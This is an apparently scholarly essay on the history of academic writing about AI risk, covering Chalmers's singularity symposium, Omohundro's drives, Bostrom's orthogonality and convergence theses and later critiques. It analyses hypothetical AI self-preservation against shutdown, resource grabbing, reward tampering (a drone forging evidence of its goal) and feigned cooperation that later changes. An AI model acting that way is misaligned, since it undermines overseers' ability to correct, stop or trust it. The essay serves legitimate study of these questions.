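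Goertzel proposed that humanity build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers. It would stop anyone from building more advanced AI, either permanently or until people understood how to build it safely. It might also protect people against dangerous uses of nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that the nanny could be ready in time. A nanny at a given level of intelligence is harder to build than an ordinary AI at the same level. By the time it is finished, somebody else will probably have an ordinary AI at the next level, and the nanny will be obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could still ruin the plan. The objection is strong if there is an open race. It would be weaker if governments had already restricted the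 hardware, although they would then be doing much of the nanny's work themselves. The nanny would also be a superhuman system with power over everyone, so its builders would have to get its goals right before they had the extra time it was supposed to provide.

The writer Pamela McCorduck raised a related doubt about instilling human values in machines. According to Awret, she considered those values too varied for simple constraints. Chalmers didn't answer this in his reply, although it applies to his preference for machines that value what people value.

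That preference went together with a hope that people would eventually merge with the machines by uploading their minds to computers. If uploading kills the person, merging this way would lead to human extinction, and several philosophers discussed whether it does. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argued that a person can't vanish in Australia and reappear in the United States as a program, because objects don't jump between places. Chalmers replied that some objects can, such as universities. Yale moved to New Haven from another town, and it could have done so by decree without passing through the places in between. He also insisted that gradual uploading, in which engineers replace one neuron at a time, involves no such jump.

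The philosopher Barry Dainton thought that people would survive gradual uploading, because their stream of consciousness could continue, but would not survive sudden uploading. The psychologist Susan Blackmore denied that anyone survives even from one day to the next, and found the thought liberating. Chalmers leaned towards a similar view when he doubted that there were deep facts about identity, though he couldn't stop caring about his own future. On that view, uploading is no worse than ordinary life.

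### What the format vetted

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. If the universe expanded forever, its black holes would evaporate, and Tipler held that this would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that information about a system's past is never lost. He reasoned that the universe must therefore eventually collapse. To avoid contradicting the second law of thermodynamics, the collapse would have to follow a particular pattern, with endless rounds of squeezing in different directions. Tipler thought that only intelligent beings could produce this pattern, and that the heat and pressure would kill any carbon-based life. He concluded that artificial intelligence must exist to produce it.

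Chalmers said that he lacked the expertise to assess this, but expected most physicists to question several of the steps. Astronomers had also known since 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look less likely. The conclusion doesn't follow even if the physics is right. Chalmers noted that life that isn't carbon-based, or AI no more intelligent than people, might do what the argument requires. The argument also gives no reason to expect superintelligence within centuries, since the collapse would be billions of years away.

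A physicist refereeing Tipler's argument would probably have objected to much of it before publication. Awret summarised it in the introduction without criticising it, and the only printed response came from Chalmers, a philosopher who couldn't check the physics. Publishing signed criticism works badly when neither the target article's author nor the guest editor knows the field, though it works well when the author can answer it, as Chalmers could with Bringsjord.

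An ordinary round of review might have caught some smaller slips. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, read the 2010 article as a cunningly plotted mystery story and spent most of his commentary on why Chalmers believes physical processes don't fully explain consciousness. Chalmers complained that Dennett had misquoted him as saying no argument could change his mind. Greenfield wrote that the article didn't define "singularity", although its first sentence does. After a miscommunication with the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary, and he posted a corrected version online.

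Awret, the guest editor, thanks two of the commentators, Goertzel for "sound advice" and Plotnitsky for useful discussions. He also thanks Chalmers, whose paper was under discussion, for helping in many ways. There is nothing improper in this, since a guest editor would naturally consult people who knew the subject, but an ordinary journal keeps its referees at a distance from the author.

In 2016 Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, brought out the symposium as a book under Awret's editorship, with the title *The Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us (and Would We Want It To)?*

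## Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses in Minds and Machines

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter depended on the assumption, which he mostly left undefended, that an AI with a badly chosen goal would have a use for nearly all the matter within its reach. Stephen Omohundro defended a similar claim in a conference paper published the same year, and Bostrom defended one more carefully in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. Both argued that people can predict some of an intelligent machine's behavior without knowing its goal.

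### Omohundro's chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. Omohundro put the paper online in November 2007, and it came out in the conference proceedings in February 2008. His main example is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took great care, he thought, the robot would resist being turned off, make copies of itself and take resources that belonged to others, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

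His argument covers any system that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in March 2008, he says it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A system that improves its own software benefits for the rest of its existence, but if it changes its goals by mistake, it may spend that time working against what it now values. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to state its goals explicitly, because a goal that is only implied by a complicated program might not survive the next revision.

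A system's goals can also conflict. For example, a robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how to divide its time between them. Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They call an agent rational if it chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro relies on a theorem that any other agent can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for instance, could drive in circles indefinitely. Evolution and markets remove only the irrationalities that rivals are already exploiting, but a system that can inspect its own design could look for all of its irrationalities before rivals exploit them. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will come to resemble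 the rational agents of economics.

Such a system would use its current utility function to judge any proposed change to that function, much as Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and resists an arsonist who wants to make it love burning them. The system would also protect the way it measures success. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize an internal counter of wins, it can raise the counter and stop playing, but if its goal is to win games, it can work out that raising the counter wins none. Omohundro's real example of a system inflating its measure of success is Eurisko, a 1976 program in which one rule earned a very high rating by getting credit for other rules' successes.

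The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to protect itself, even without a fear of death. Suppose its utility is the number of games it will win, it would win 1,000 more if left running, and there is an even chance that somebody will turn it off before the next game. Its expected number of wins is 500. An action that lowers the chance of being turned off to 40 per cent raises that number to 600, so the robot gains from the action as long as it gives up fewer than 100 wins by taking it.

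Finally, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. A system can get these by trade and exploration or by theft and coercion, and it won't weigh the harm that theft and coercion do to other people unless its designers have made it do so. Omohundro said that the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He thought some effects would be good, since the same pressure would make systems use resources efficiently, and a system weaker than its neighbours might support institutions that protect the weak.

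Omohundro defined "drives" as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The robot in the example above would leave the switch alone if its utility function counted interference with its operators as a loss of 200 games. Omohundro was describing default behaviour, and he wanted researchers to learn how to prevent it through the design of utility functions and of the society in which such systems would operate. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had seen no evidence that creating goals in line with human values was extremely hard, though simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

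He also recalled that some audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as human, or that his reasoning applied only to systems that had evolved or had emotions. Those objections fail because the calculation about the switch depends on neither evolution nor emotion. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) contains a better objection. A chess program searches through positions on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside them. No position represents somebody pulling out the plug, so a faster computer would only make the program search more positions. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that represent the world, including themselves. He assumes that his robot is such a system,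 but few if any existed in 2008.

### How Bostrom's paper reached print

Bostrom's paper came out of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI held in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Anatolia College there who also had a fellowship at Oxford, organised it. According to the conference website, Bostrom was one of ten invited speakers, in addition to the three keynote speakers. He was also on the programme committee, and an Oxford research programme on future technology was among the sponsors.

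Müller (2011), in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October*, reported that 52 people had spoken after "rigorous double blind reviewing", in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. The invited speakers presumably didn't have to compete for places this way. Müller planned to publish their papers in a journal issue and the other papers in a Springer book.

The journal issue appeared in mid-2012. Müller (2012), in *Theory and Philosophy of AI*, put Bostrom's paper first, followed by an essay from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research. The other three papers were about how systematic human thought is, how to build a conscious robot, and what kind of computation is enough for thinking.

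Müller invited the papers, but referees also read them. The conference website congratulates the authors on getting through "two review stages", and Bostrom (2012) thanks three anonymous referees in *The Superintelligent Will*. This is clearer evidence of refereeing than exists for Yudkowsky's chapter or the commentaries on Chalmers, but it doesn't show what the referees asked for or whether any of them doubted the theses. The nine readers Bostrom thanks by name include Armstrong and Sandberg, his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute.

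Dreyfus had opened the conference by warning of what he called the first step fallacy, in which AI researchers succeed at something and conclude that all the remaining steps to human intelligence are feasible too. In the last keynote, the philosopher James Moor warned of the opposite mistake in ethics, refusing to take a first step towards responsible machines because we don't know whether anyone can take the last. Dreyfus's objection concerns whether anybody will build a superintelligence, while Bostrom assumed for the sake of argument that somebody would and asked what goals it would have. A reader could agree with both essays, so printing them side by side did less to test Bostrom's argument than it might seem.

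Müller thought the subject was gaining status. In his report he noted "a move towards respectability" for discussions of the singularity, and in his introduction to the issue he called the notion "now acceptable". He was partly describing his own decisions, since he had invited Bostrom and put the paper at the front of the issue.

### The orthogonality thesis

Like Yudkowsky before him, Bostrom starts with the human habit of expecting other minds to resemble ours. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would have looked almost the same side by side, though the two people seem vastly different to us. An alien might care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an AI needn't care about any of these. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi forever, or fill the reachable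 universe with paperclips.

Bostrom generalised this into the orthogonality thesis, which treats an agent's intelligence and its final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake, as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom says "more or less any" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he adds in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and it doesn't follow that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

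Philosophers who believe in moral facts can object, much as Chalmers had on Kant's behalf, that a superintelligence would become moral because it would discover moral truths, and anybody who really grasps that an action is wrong has some motive not to do it. One reply is Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom gave three ways the orthogonality thesis might survive even if Hume was wrong.

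A machine's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs supplied. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or somebody might build a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, but still steers effectively towards a goal.

All three depend on what Bostrom means by intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. Some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but points out that such a man could still be very good at planning. Similarly, a machine might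 lack some faculty needed to appreciate moral facts and still be better than any human at achieving its goals. Bostrom chose this narrower concept because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, which doesn't depend on whether philosophers would call them rational.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), on the philosopher John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, assesses the three replies as Bostrom repeated them in his 2014 book. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the reply about overriding desires, since a realist thinks moral beliefs override everything else. He has trouble imagining a system with nothing like beliefs or desires. He finds the remaining reply harder to defeat, because Bostrom need only claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee true moral beliefs. Danaher is inclined to accept a version of the moral objection, but he thinks it is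 so uncertain that people should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were correct.

The second reply can be strengthened. A machine that predicts people well would have to know a lot about morality, because moral beliefs affect what people do. But it could use this knowledge the way a historian uses knowledge of a religion they don't share. The realist needs to show that predicting people well requires accepting moral claims, not just knowing who accepts them.

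### Five goals that serve almost any other

Bostrom thought there were at least three ways to predict something about a superintelligence, even if its intelligence reveals little about its goals. If its designers were competent, it would pursue the goal they gave it. If they had copied a human brain, it might keep some of that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. And even if nobody knew its final goal, people could predict some of its behavior by asking what would be useful for almost any goal.

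The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's version of the third approach. He claims that several instrumental values, meaning things worth having as a means, would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that these values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He describes five such values.

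Self-preservation is first on Bostrom's list. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. Bostrom claims only that such an agent would care about its survival to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions. A program that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy.

Bostrom therefore considers goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged, more fundamental than survival. If an agent's goals change, it will stop the work even though it survives, whereas a copy with the same goals will carry on. Omohundro had listed three cases in which a system would alter its own utility function: when the function perversely refers to itself, when it is so large that storing it is a burden, and when a threat is believable only if the system really comes to value revenge. Bostrom's list is similar but says more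 about dealings with others. An agent might make keeping its word a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise do business with it. He also notes that people sometimes choose to change what they value, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child later.

Cognitive enhancement is the third goal, because better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions. Take an agent that can have 50 paperclips for certain or gamble on an even chance of 100 or none. It expects 50 either way. If it could find out beforehand how the gamble would end, it would expect

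½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75,

so the information is worth 25 paperclips. But if finding out costs 30, the agent is better off ignorant. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning against part of Omohundro's case. An agent with inconsistent beliefs may be vulnerable to a clever bookmaker, who could offer it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. If it doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or never bets, it has little reason to spend effort on removing every inconsistency. An agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own either. Bostrom's example of an animal that stops needing its brain is the sea squirt, which digests part of it after settling permanently on a rock, and he compares it to academics who get tenure. He expects an agent to value enhancement very highly in one special case, where its goals are nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence and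 shape the future as it liked.

The fourth goal is better technology, which produces more of what an agent wants from the same inputs. Pursuing it also has drawbacks, and what counts as better depends on the agent's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms, for example, may have judged their own interests correctly. The case for this goal is clearest for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. It could use almost any technology that gave it more control over matter, probably including spacecraft that build copies of themselves.

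The last goal is acquiring resources. People often want wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that even a machine with no society to impress would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount. With advanced technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose, and once a single self-copying probe exists, collecting more takes very little effort. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend the planet or to calculate how best to arrange it. Impatience would not stop the expansion either. An agent that counts benefits a century from now at a tenth of their present value would discount the resources needed to launch a probe then by the same factor, so the comparison stays the same.

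A goal that looks limited may not stop an agent from acquiring more resources, as Bostrom shows with an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be certain that it counted correctly and that none is defective. Suppose the chance of a fault is 1 per cent and each round of inspection and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. The benefits shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will keep checking, and acquiring resources to check with, as long as this has no drawbacks and no other action would raise its expected utility more.

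Bostrom states that condition himself, and the outcome depends on it. If the agent counts each round as a loss equal to a 0.0001 chance of success, it stops after the second. An agent that needed to be only 99 per cent sure would never start. So the example shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but not that modest behaviour is hard to produce.

Resource acquisition has other exceptions. An agent without an easy way to travel through space may find expansion a waste of effort, and one that arrives late may find that others have taken everything. If an agent suspects it has powerful rivals, strategy matters in ways Bostrom admitted nobody fully understood. He also warned that knowing an agent's instrumental goals doesn't make its actions predictable, because a superintelligence might pursue them by methods people would never think of.

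Bostrom called Omohundro's work pioneering but rejected the word "drive" in a footnote, because it suggests an urge that willpower might sometimes resist. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The distinction affects predictions because an agent with a purely instrumental reason for pursuing a goal will drop it once it stops being useful, while a person may give in to a craving even when it does them no good.

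### What follows from the two theses together

If the orthogonality thesis is true, people can't assume that a superintelligence will be kind, curious or humble just because wise humans are. The convergence thesis implies that even a superintelligence with a pointless goal, such as calculating pi, might not leave people alone. It would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and Bostrom notes that humans are certainly physical resources and might be threats.

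The combination also limits how much people can learn by watching a machine behave well. An agent whose goal is to compute decimals of pi may cooperate with people for years because cooperating gets it more decimals. If it later expects to get more decimals without people, its behaviour will change at once, although its goal has not. Bostrom concludes that people shouldn't rely on instrumental reasons to keep a powerful machine safe.

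The theses don't establish how likely any of this is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible, then use it as a claim about what to expect. The criticism fits many uses of the thesis but applies only partly to Bostrom, who says outright that engineers might succeed in building a machine that values human welfare. He adds that a machine devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build. That was plausible if programmers had to write the goal in code. When engineers train a system on examples instead, they don't write its goal, so a short description is weaker evidence that a goal is easy to instil.

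The theses also leave open how strong an agent's instrumental reasons would be relative to its other goals, and whether any machine would be powerful enough to act on those reasons. Critics of orthogonality have mostly asked whether intelligence is independent of goals, and critics of convergence have asked how much follows from something being useful.

### Armstrong's defence, and two meanings of intelligence

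Armstrong soon defended the orthogonality thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, published in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*. He admits that the thesis "taken literally, is false". No agent can stay intelligent while successfully pursuing the goal of becoming less intelligent, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. His restricted version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

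The orthogonality thesis is easy to support in theory. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, so changing the signal changes its goal without changing its intelligence. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which an agent with unlimited resources wants to design an ordinary machine to carry out its goal. Anyone who denies orthogonality must hold that for some goals the agent would have to fail, and that a human society that spent a million years trying to build an efficient machine with such a goal would have to fail too.

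For human-level machines, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, including those of saints, serial killers and accountants. If engineers can build a human-level AI, they could presumably build one with any goal some human has had, and then modify it.

Armstrong then considers machines far beyond the human level and separates two opposing views. One is that large categories of goals would be out of reach, and the other is that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a small set of goals, such as moral ones. The second is much harder to believe, because it requires that designers who knew about the effect and tried to prevent it would always fail. He also argues from oracles, superintelligent systems that only answer questions. If anyone could build one, a human-level AI with any goal could ask it what each possible action would lead to and choose accordingly,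 so the two together would amount to a superintelligence with that goal.

These arguments make orthogonality hard to deny as a claim about possibility. Armstrong concedes that they don't prove it for machines people could actually build, and that it matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't produce good goals on its own. Chalmers saw confining such a system as a useful precaution but not a dependable solution. So did the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in *Minds and Machines* the same year.

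The best-known criticism of how people use the orthogonality thesis came from the editor who had published it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises of what they call the standard argument: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two. The first premise is about general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If so, the conclusion that AI threatens human existence doesn't follow.

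Supporters could use one meaning of intelligence throughout, but Müller and Cannon think neither works. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. And a purely instrumental system such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, poses no threat because it can't consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to do so and notice, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that can notice this couldn't also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go.

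Müller and Cannon consider two ways supporters could repair the argument. Supporters could claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflection, but then they could hardly call human extinction a risk in any sense that others must accept. Or they could say that a machine might recognize what is right but have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it needs a separate argument.

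The mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed, concluding in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the standard argument was "very much alive and kicking". He had already examined four lines of criticism, including moral realism and the untidiness of human motives, in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). He found none conclusive, but thought they gave reason for caution about predictions based on the two theses.

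Bostrom's paper can be used to answer Müller and Cannon, who compare the thought that a machine can't win after somebody turns it off with the thought that some things matter more than winning. Any system with a good enough model of the world can work out the first by prediction, but the second is an evaluation, and the machine needs a standard by which to make it. If its only standard is winning, reflection will lead it to keep that goal, for the same reason that Omohundro's book lover refuses to become an arsonist. It could do so while understanding that people rank other things higher.

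This is enough to show that both premises can use the same meaning of intelligence, but it assumes a machine with a single, settled standard. People have many conflicting values, which is partly why their values change when they reflect on them. A machine with conflicting values might also revise them, and nobody can tell from the orthogonality thesis which kind of machine engineers will build.

### From useful to likely

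Recent critics of convergence have focused on the word "implying", which Bostrom uses to join the two halves of the thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that some things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

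People often try to fill the gap by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from the ones people want them to have. Thorstad replies that almost any system will be misaligned to some degree, including a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument needs machines that barely mind disempowering humanity, or that want something else enough to do it anyway. The standard examples of training gone wrong are much milder. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad also argues that the attempts since 2021 to prove mathematically that most goals lead to seeking power don't establish the catastrophic version of the claim either.

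Thorstad is right that Bostrom's inference needs another premise, and the bank example shows that this premise would be about a machine's scruples. Thorstad's scruples restrain him, but if orthogonality is true, an intelligent machine might not have any. Whether real machines will have scruples, and whether these will hold when the stakes are high, depends on how engineers build them. Thorstad's evidence on this is thin. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had the power and nobody was asking.

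Other philosophers have reached intermediate positions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow found that randomly chosen desires make an agent somewhat more likely to make certain choices but don't guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of convergence but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". In the chess example, the robot's expected gain from protecting itself was 100 wins, but without knowing what else it values, nobody can say whether that is enough to make it do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that although survival is useful for many goals, this doesn't establish that people would find it catastrophically hard to shut an AI down. That conclusion needs much stronger premises, which must also be defended.

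Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory to formalize the claim about power and found "at least an element of truth" in it. But people can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power unless they know what it wants. A large sum of money and a large army, for example, are useful for different things. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. This fits Bostrom's paper well, because his firmest predictions about technology and resources are about a singleton. The thesis is therefore least informative about the weaker systems that people would have to deal with first.

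Researchers can now look for instrumental reasoning in language models, but the results bear on the two theses only indirectly. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines versions of OLMo-3 saved at different stages of training, including training in which the model earns rewards for answers that software can check. A second model scores each response to six groups of tasks based on the classic convergent goals, and the "instrumental rate" is the share of responses that score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the rates can show whether a kind of training makes such responses more common, but not whether the responses serve a final goal, since a model may also produce them because it was trained on many stories about ambitious machines. A low rate wouldn't refute the convergence thesis either, because Bostrom's claim is about agents that have goals and are intelligent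 enough to see what would advance them. The orthogonality thesis is even harder to test this way. If every model so far had decent goals, that would be good news about how companies train them, but an intelligent machine with other goals would still be possible.

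## Conference papers and the Springer volume Singularity Hypotheses

Omohundro presented his chess robot example at the first in a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and others soon published arguments about the dangers of AGI at the same conferences. Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses* then contained nineteen chapters, most of them followed by signed criticism.

### The AGI conferences

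Ben Goertzel was the main organiser of the series. The first meeting took place in Memphis in March 2008, and he edited its proceedings with the computer scientists Pei Wang and Stan Franklin. They wanted a forum for research on machines with broad abilities, because most AI researchers then worked on separate problems such as speech recognition. Hutter and Schmidhuber, who both later commented on Chalmers's article, helped edit the 2010 and 2011 volumes.

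For the 2011 meeting in Mountain View, California, the organisers accepted about half of the 103 submissions, 28 as full papers and 26 as short ones. Dewey (2011), *Learning what to value*, was among them. Dewey's and Yudkowsky's papers were each six pages long, which suggests that they were short papers. The large general AI conferences typically accepted a quarter of their submissions or fewer, from a much bigger pool, so acceptance at AGI was weaker evidence of quality and counted for less in the wider field. However, AGI reviewers were more likely to know the mathematics of idealised agents and didn't need persuading that general AI was worth discussing.

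### Dewey's agents that learn what to value

Daniel Dewey started from the problem that a capable reinforcement learning agent may be able to seize control of its reward more easily than it can do the work people want. Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky had criticized in 2008, lists Dewey's paper with two others from the same meeting that used the mathematics of rational agents. In one of those two, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its inputs, and argued that a reward-seeking agent would use it.

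Dewey replaced the reward with a utility function that scores the whole interaction history, meaning everything the agent observes and does. If *h* is a possible history, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P(*h* | past, action) × U(*h*).

This alone guarantees nothing, since Dewey proved that any agent at all can be described this way. Somebody also has to write U, and people can't state exactly what they want. So Dewey gave the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging, from the history, how probable each one is. The agent now maximises

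Σₕ P(*h* | past, action) × Σᵤ P(U | *h*) × U(*h*).

He called such an agent a value learner. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates it with a drone delivering a sandwich to somebody who may be at work or at home. Suppose the drone puts the chance of work at 60 per cent. A delivery to the right place is worth 1 if that place is the office, but only 0.7 if it is the home, because the sandwich gets cold on the way. Flying straight to the office has an expected value of 0.6, and flying straight to the home 0.28. If the drone can phone first, at a cost of 0.05, it expects

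0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.83.

So it phones, although nobody told it to ask.

The weak point is the rule for evidence. Suppose the drone can send itself a message from the customer's account, and its rule treats any such message as proof. If it forges one that says "office", it becomes certain of the utility function that is easier to satisfy, and expects a value of 1. Under a better rule, the forgery would not count as evidence of where the customer is, so the expected value would stay at 0.6. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents of this kind have the problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. He knew of no earlier formal treatment. Dewey had stated the idea precisely enough in his six pages for somebody else to find this serious gap and work on it.

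### Yudkowsky on complex values

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, addressed two reactions he often met when describing the problem of Friendly AI. Some people immediately proposed a simple design they thought would solve it. Others replied that constraining an AI was unnecessary or wrong. He answered the second group with his 2008 point that the code is the AI, so programmers have nothing separate to constrain.

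Yudkowsky argued against simple designs on the grounds that human values have no short description. He drew on the philosopher William Frankena's ethics textbook, which lists things people value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Evolution gave people many separate motives, and he saw no reason to expect one formula to generate them all. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* pairs this claim with the claim that value is fragile, meaning that a machine that gets human values slightly wrong could produce a future with almost nothing people care about.

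If programmers leave out one feature of human preferences, such as boredom, a machine can end up replacing a varied life with a single activity. Suppose it has 100 hours of somebody's life to fill with three activities, worth 10, 9 and 9 points an hour. If the points simply add up, the best plan is 100 hours of the first activity. If the points for each activity instead grow with the square root of the hours spent on it, as a crude stand-in for boredom, the best plan is about 38, 31 and 31 hours.

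The example depends on a machine that maximizes its formula. A machine that accepted any plan above some threshold would do less damage with the same mistake. Some things, such as faces, are also too complicated to write down but can still be learned from examples. Yudkowsky accepted this, and recommended that designers have an AI learn human values in detail and then use them as a basis for further reflection. This was close to Dewey's position, though Dewey, unlike Yudkowsky, had begun to describe how the learning would work.

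When a LessWrong post announced the longer version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one reader called it "mostly stuff we've heard before", though useful to have in one place. That description is fair, since the conference paper gave academics a citable version of an argument Yudkowsky had already made at length on blogs.

### The Oxford meeting of December 2012

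In December 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted the series in Oxford and added a companion conference, AGI Impacts, on the consequences of general AI and how to make it safe. The two events brought people who wanted to build such machines and people who worried about them to the same place for several days. Müller, who had published Bostrom's paper on the two theses that year, edited a special issue from the companion conference. *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.

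The contributors didn't all agree that AI was dangerous by default. Omohundro restated his argument about drives and proposed building limited systems with mathematical proofs of safety, then using them to help build more powerful ones. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, warned that machine ethics might not produce good social outcomes even if it succeeded technically. Armstrong and two co-authors examined famous predictions about AI, including Omohundro's, and found that experts had generally been overconfident.

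András Kornai, a computational linguist, opposed the orthogonality thesis using an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that an agent that acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them. To be consistent, it must then grant the same right to every other agent with purposes, including people. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A machine that makes paperclips needs electricity, but it can take the electricity without believing that anyone owes it any. If it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others.

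### How the editors assembled Singularity Hypotheses

*Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, contains an overview and nineteen essays. Its copyright date is 2012, but the hardcover came out in April 2013. Eden is a computer scientist, and the other three editors are philosophers. Moor had given the last keynote at Müller's 2011 conference, and Steinhart wrote one of the commentaries on Chalmers.

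The editors used both an open call and invitations. In the call, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Eden, Søraker and Moor promised a peer-reviewed volume and asked for abstracts by January 2011 and essays of about 7,000 words by September. They planned to notify authors in February 2012. In *About the Volume*, Eden, Moor and colleagues say they invited computer scientists, physicists, philosophers and others to contribute. Both chapters that Muehlhauser co-wrote thank anonymous reviewers, so referees read at least some of the essays. The editors don't say how many essays they rejected.

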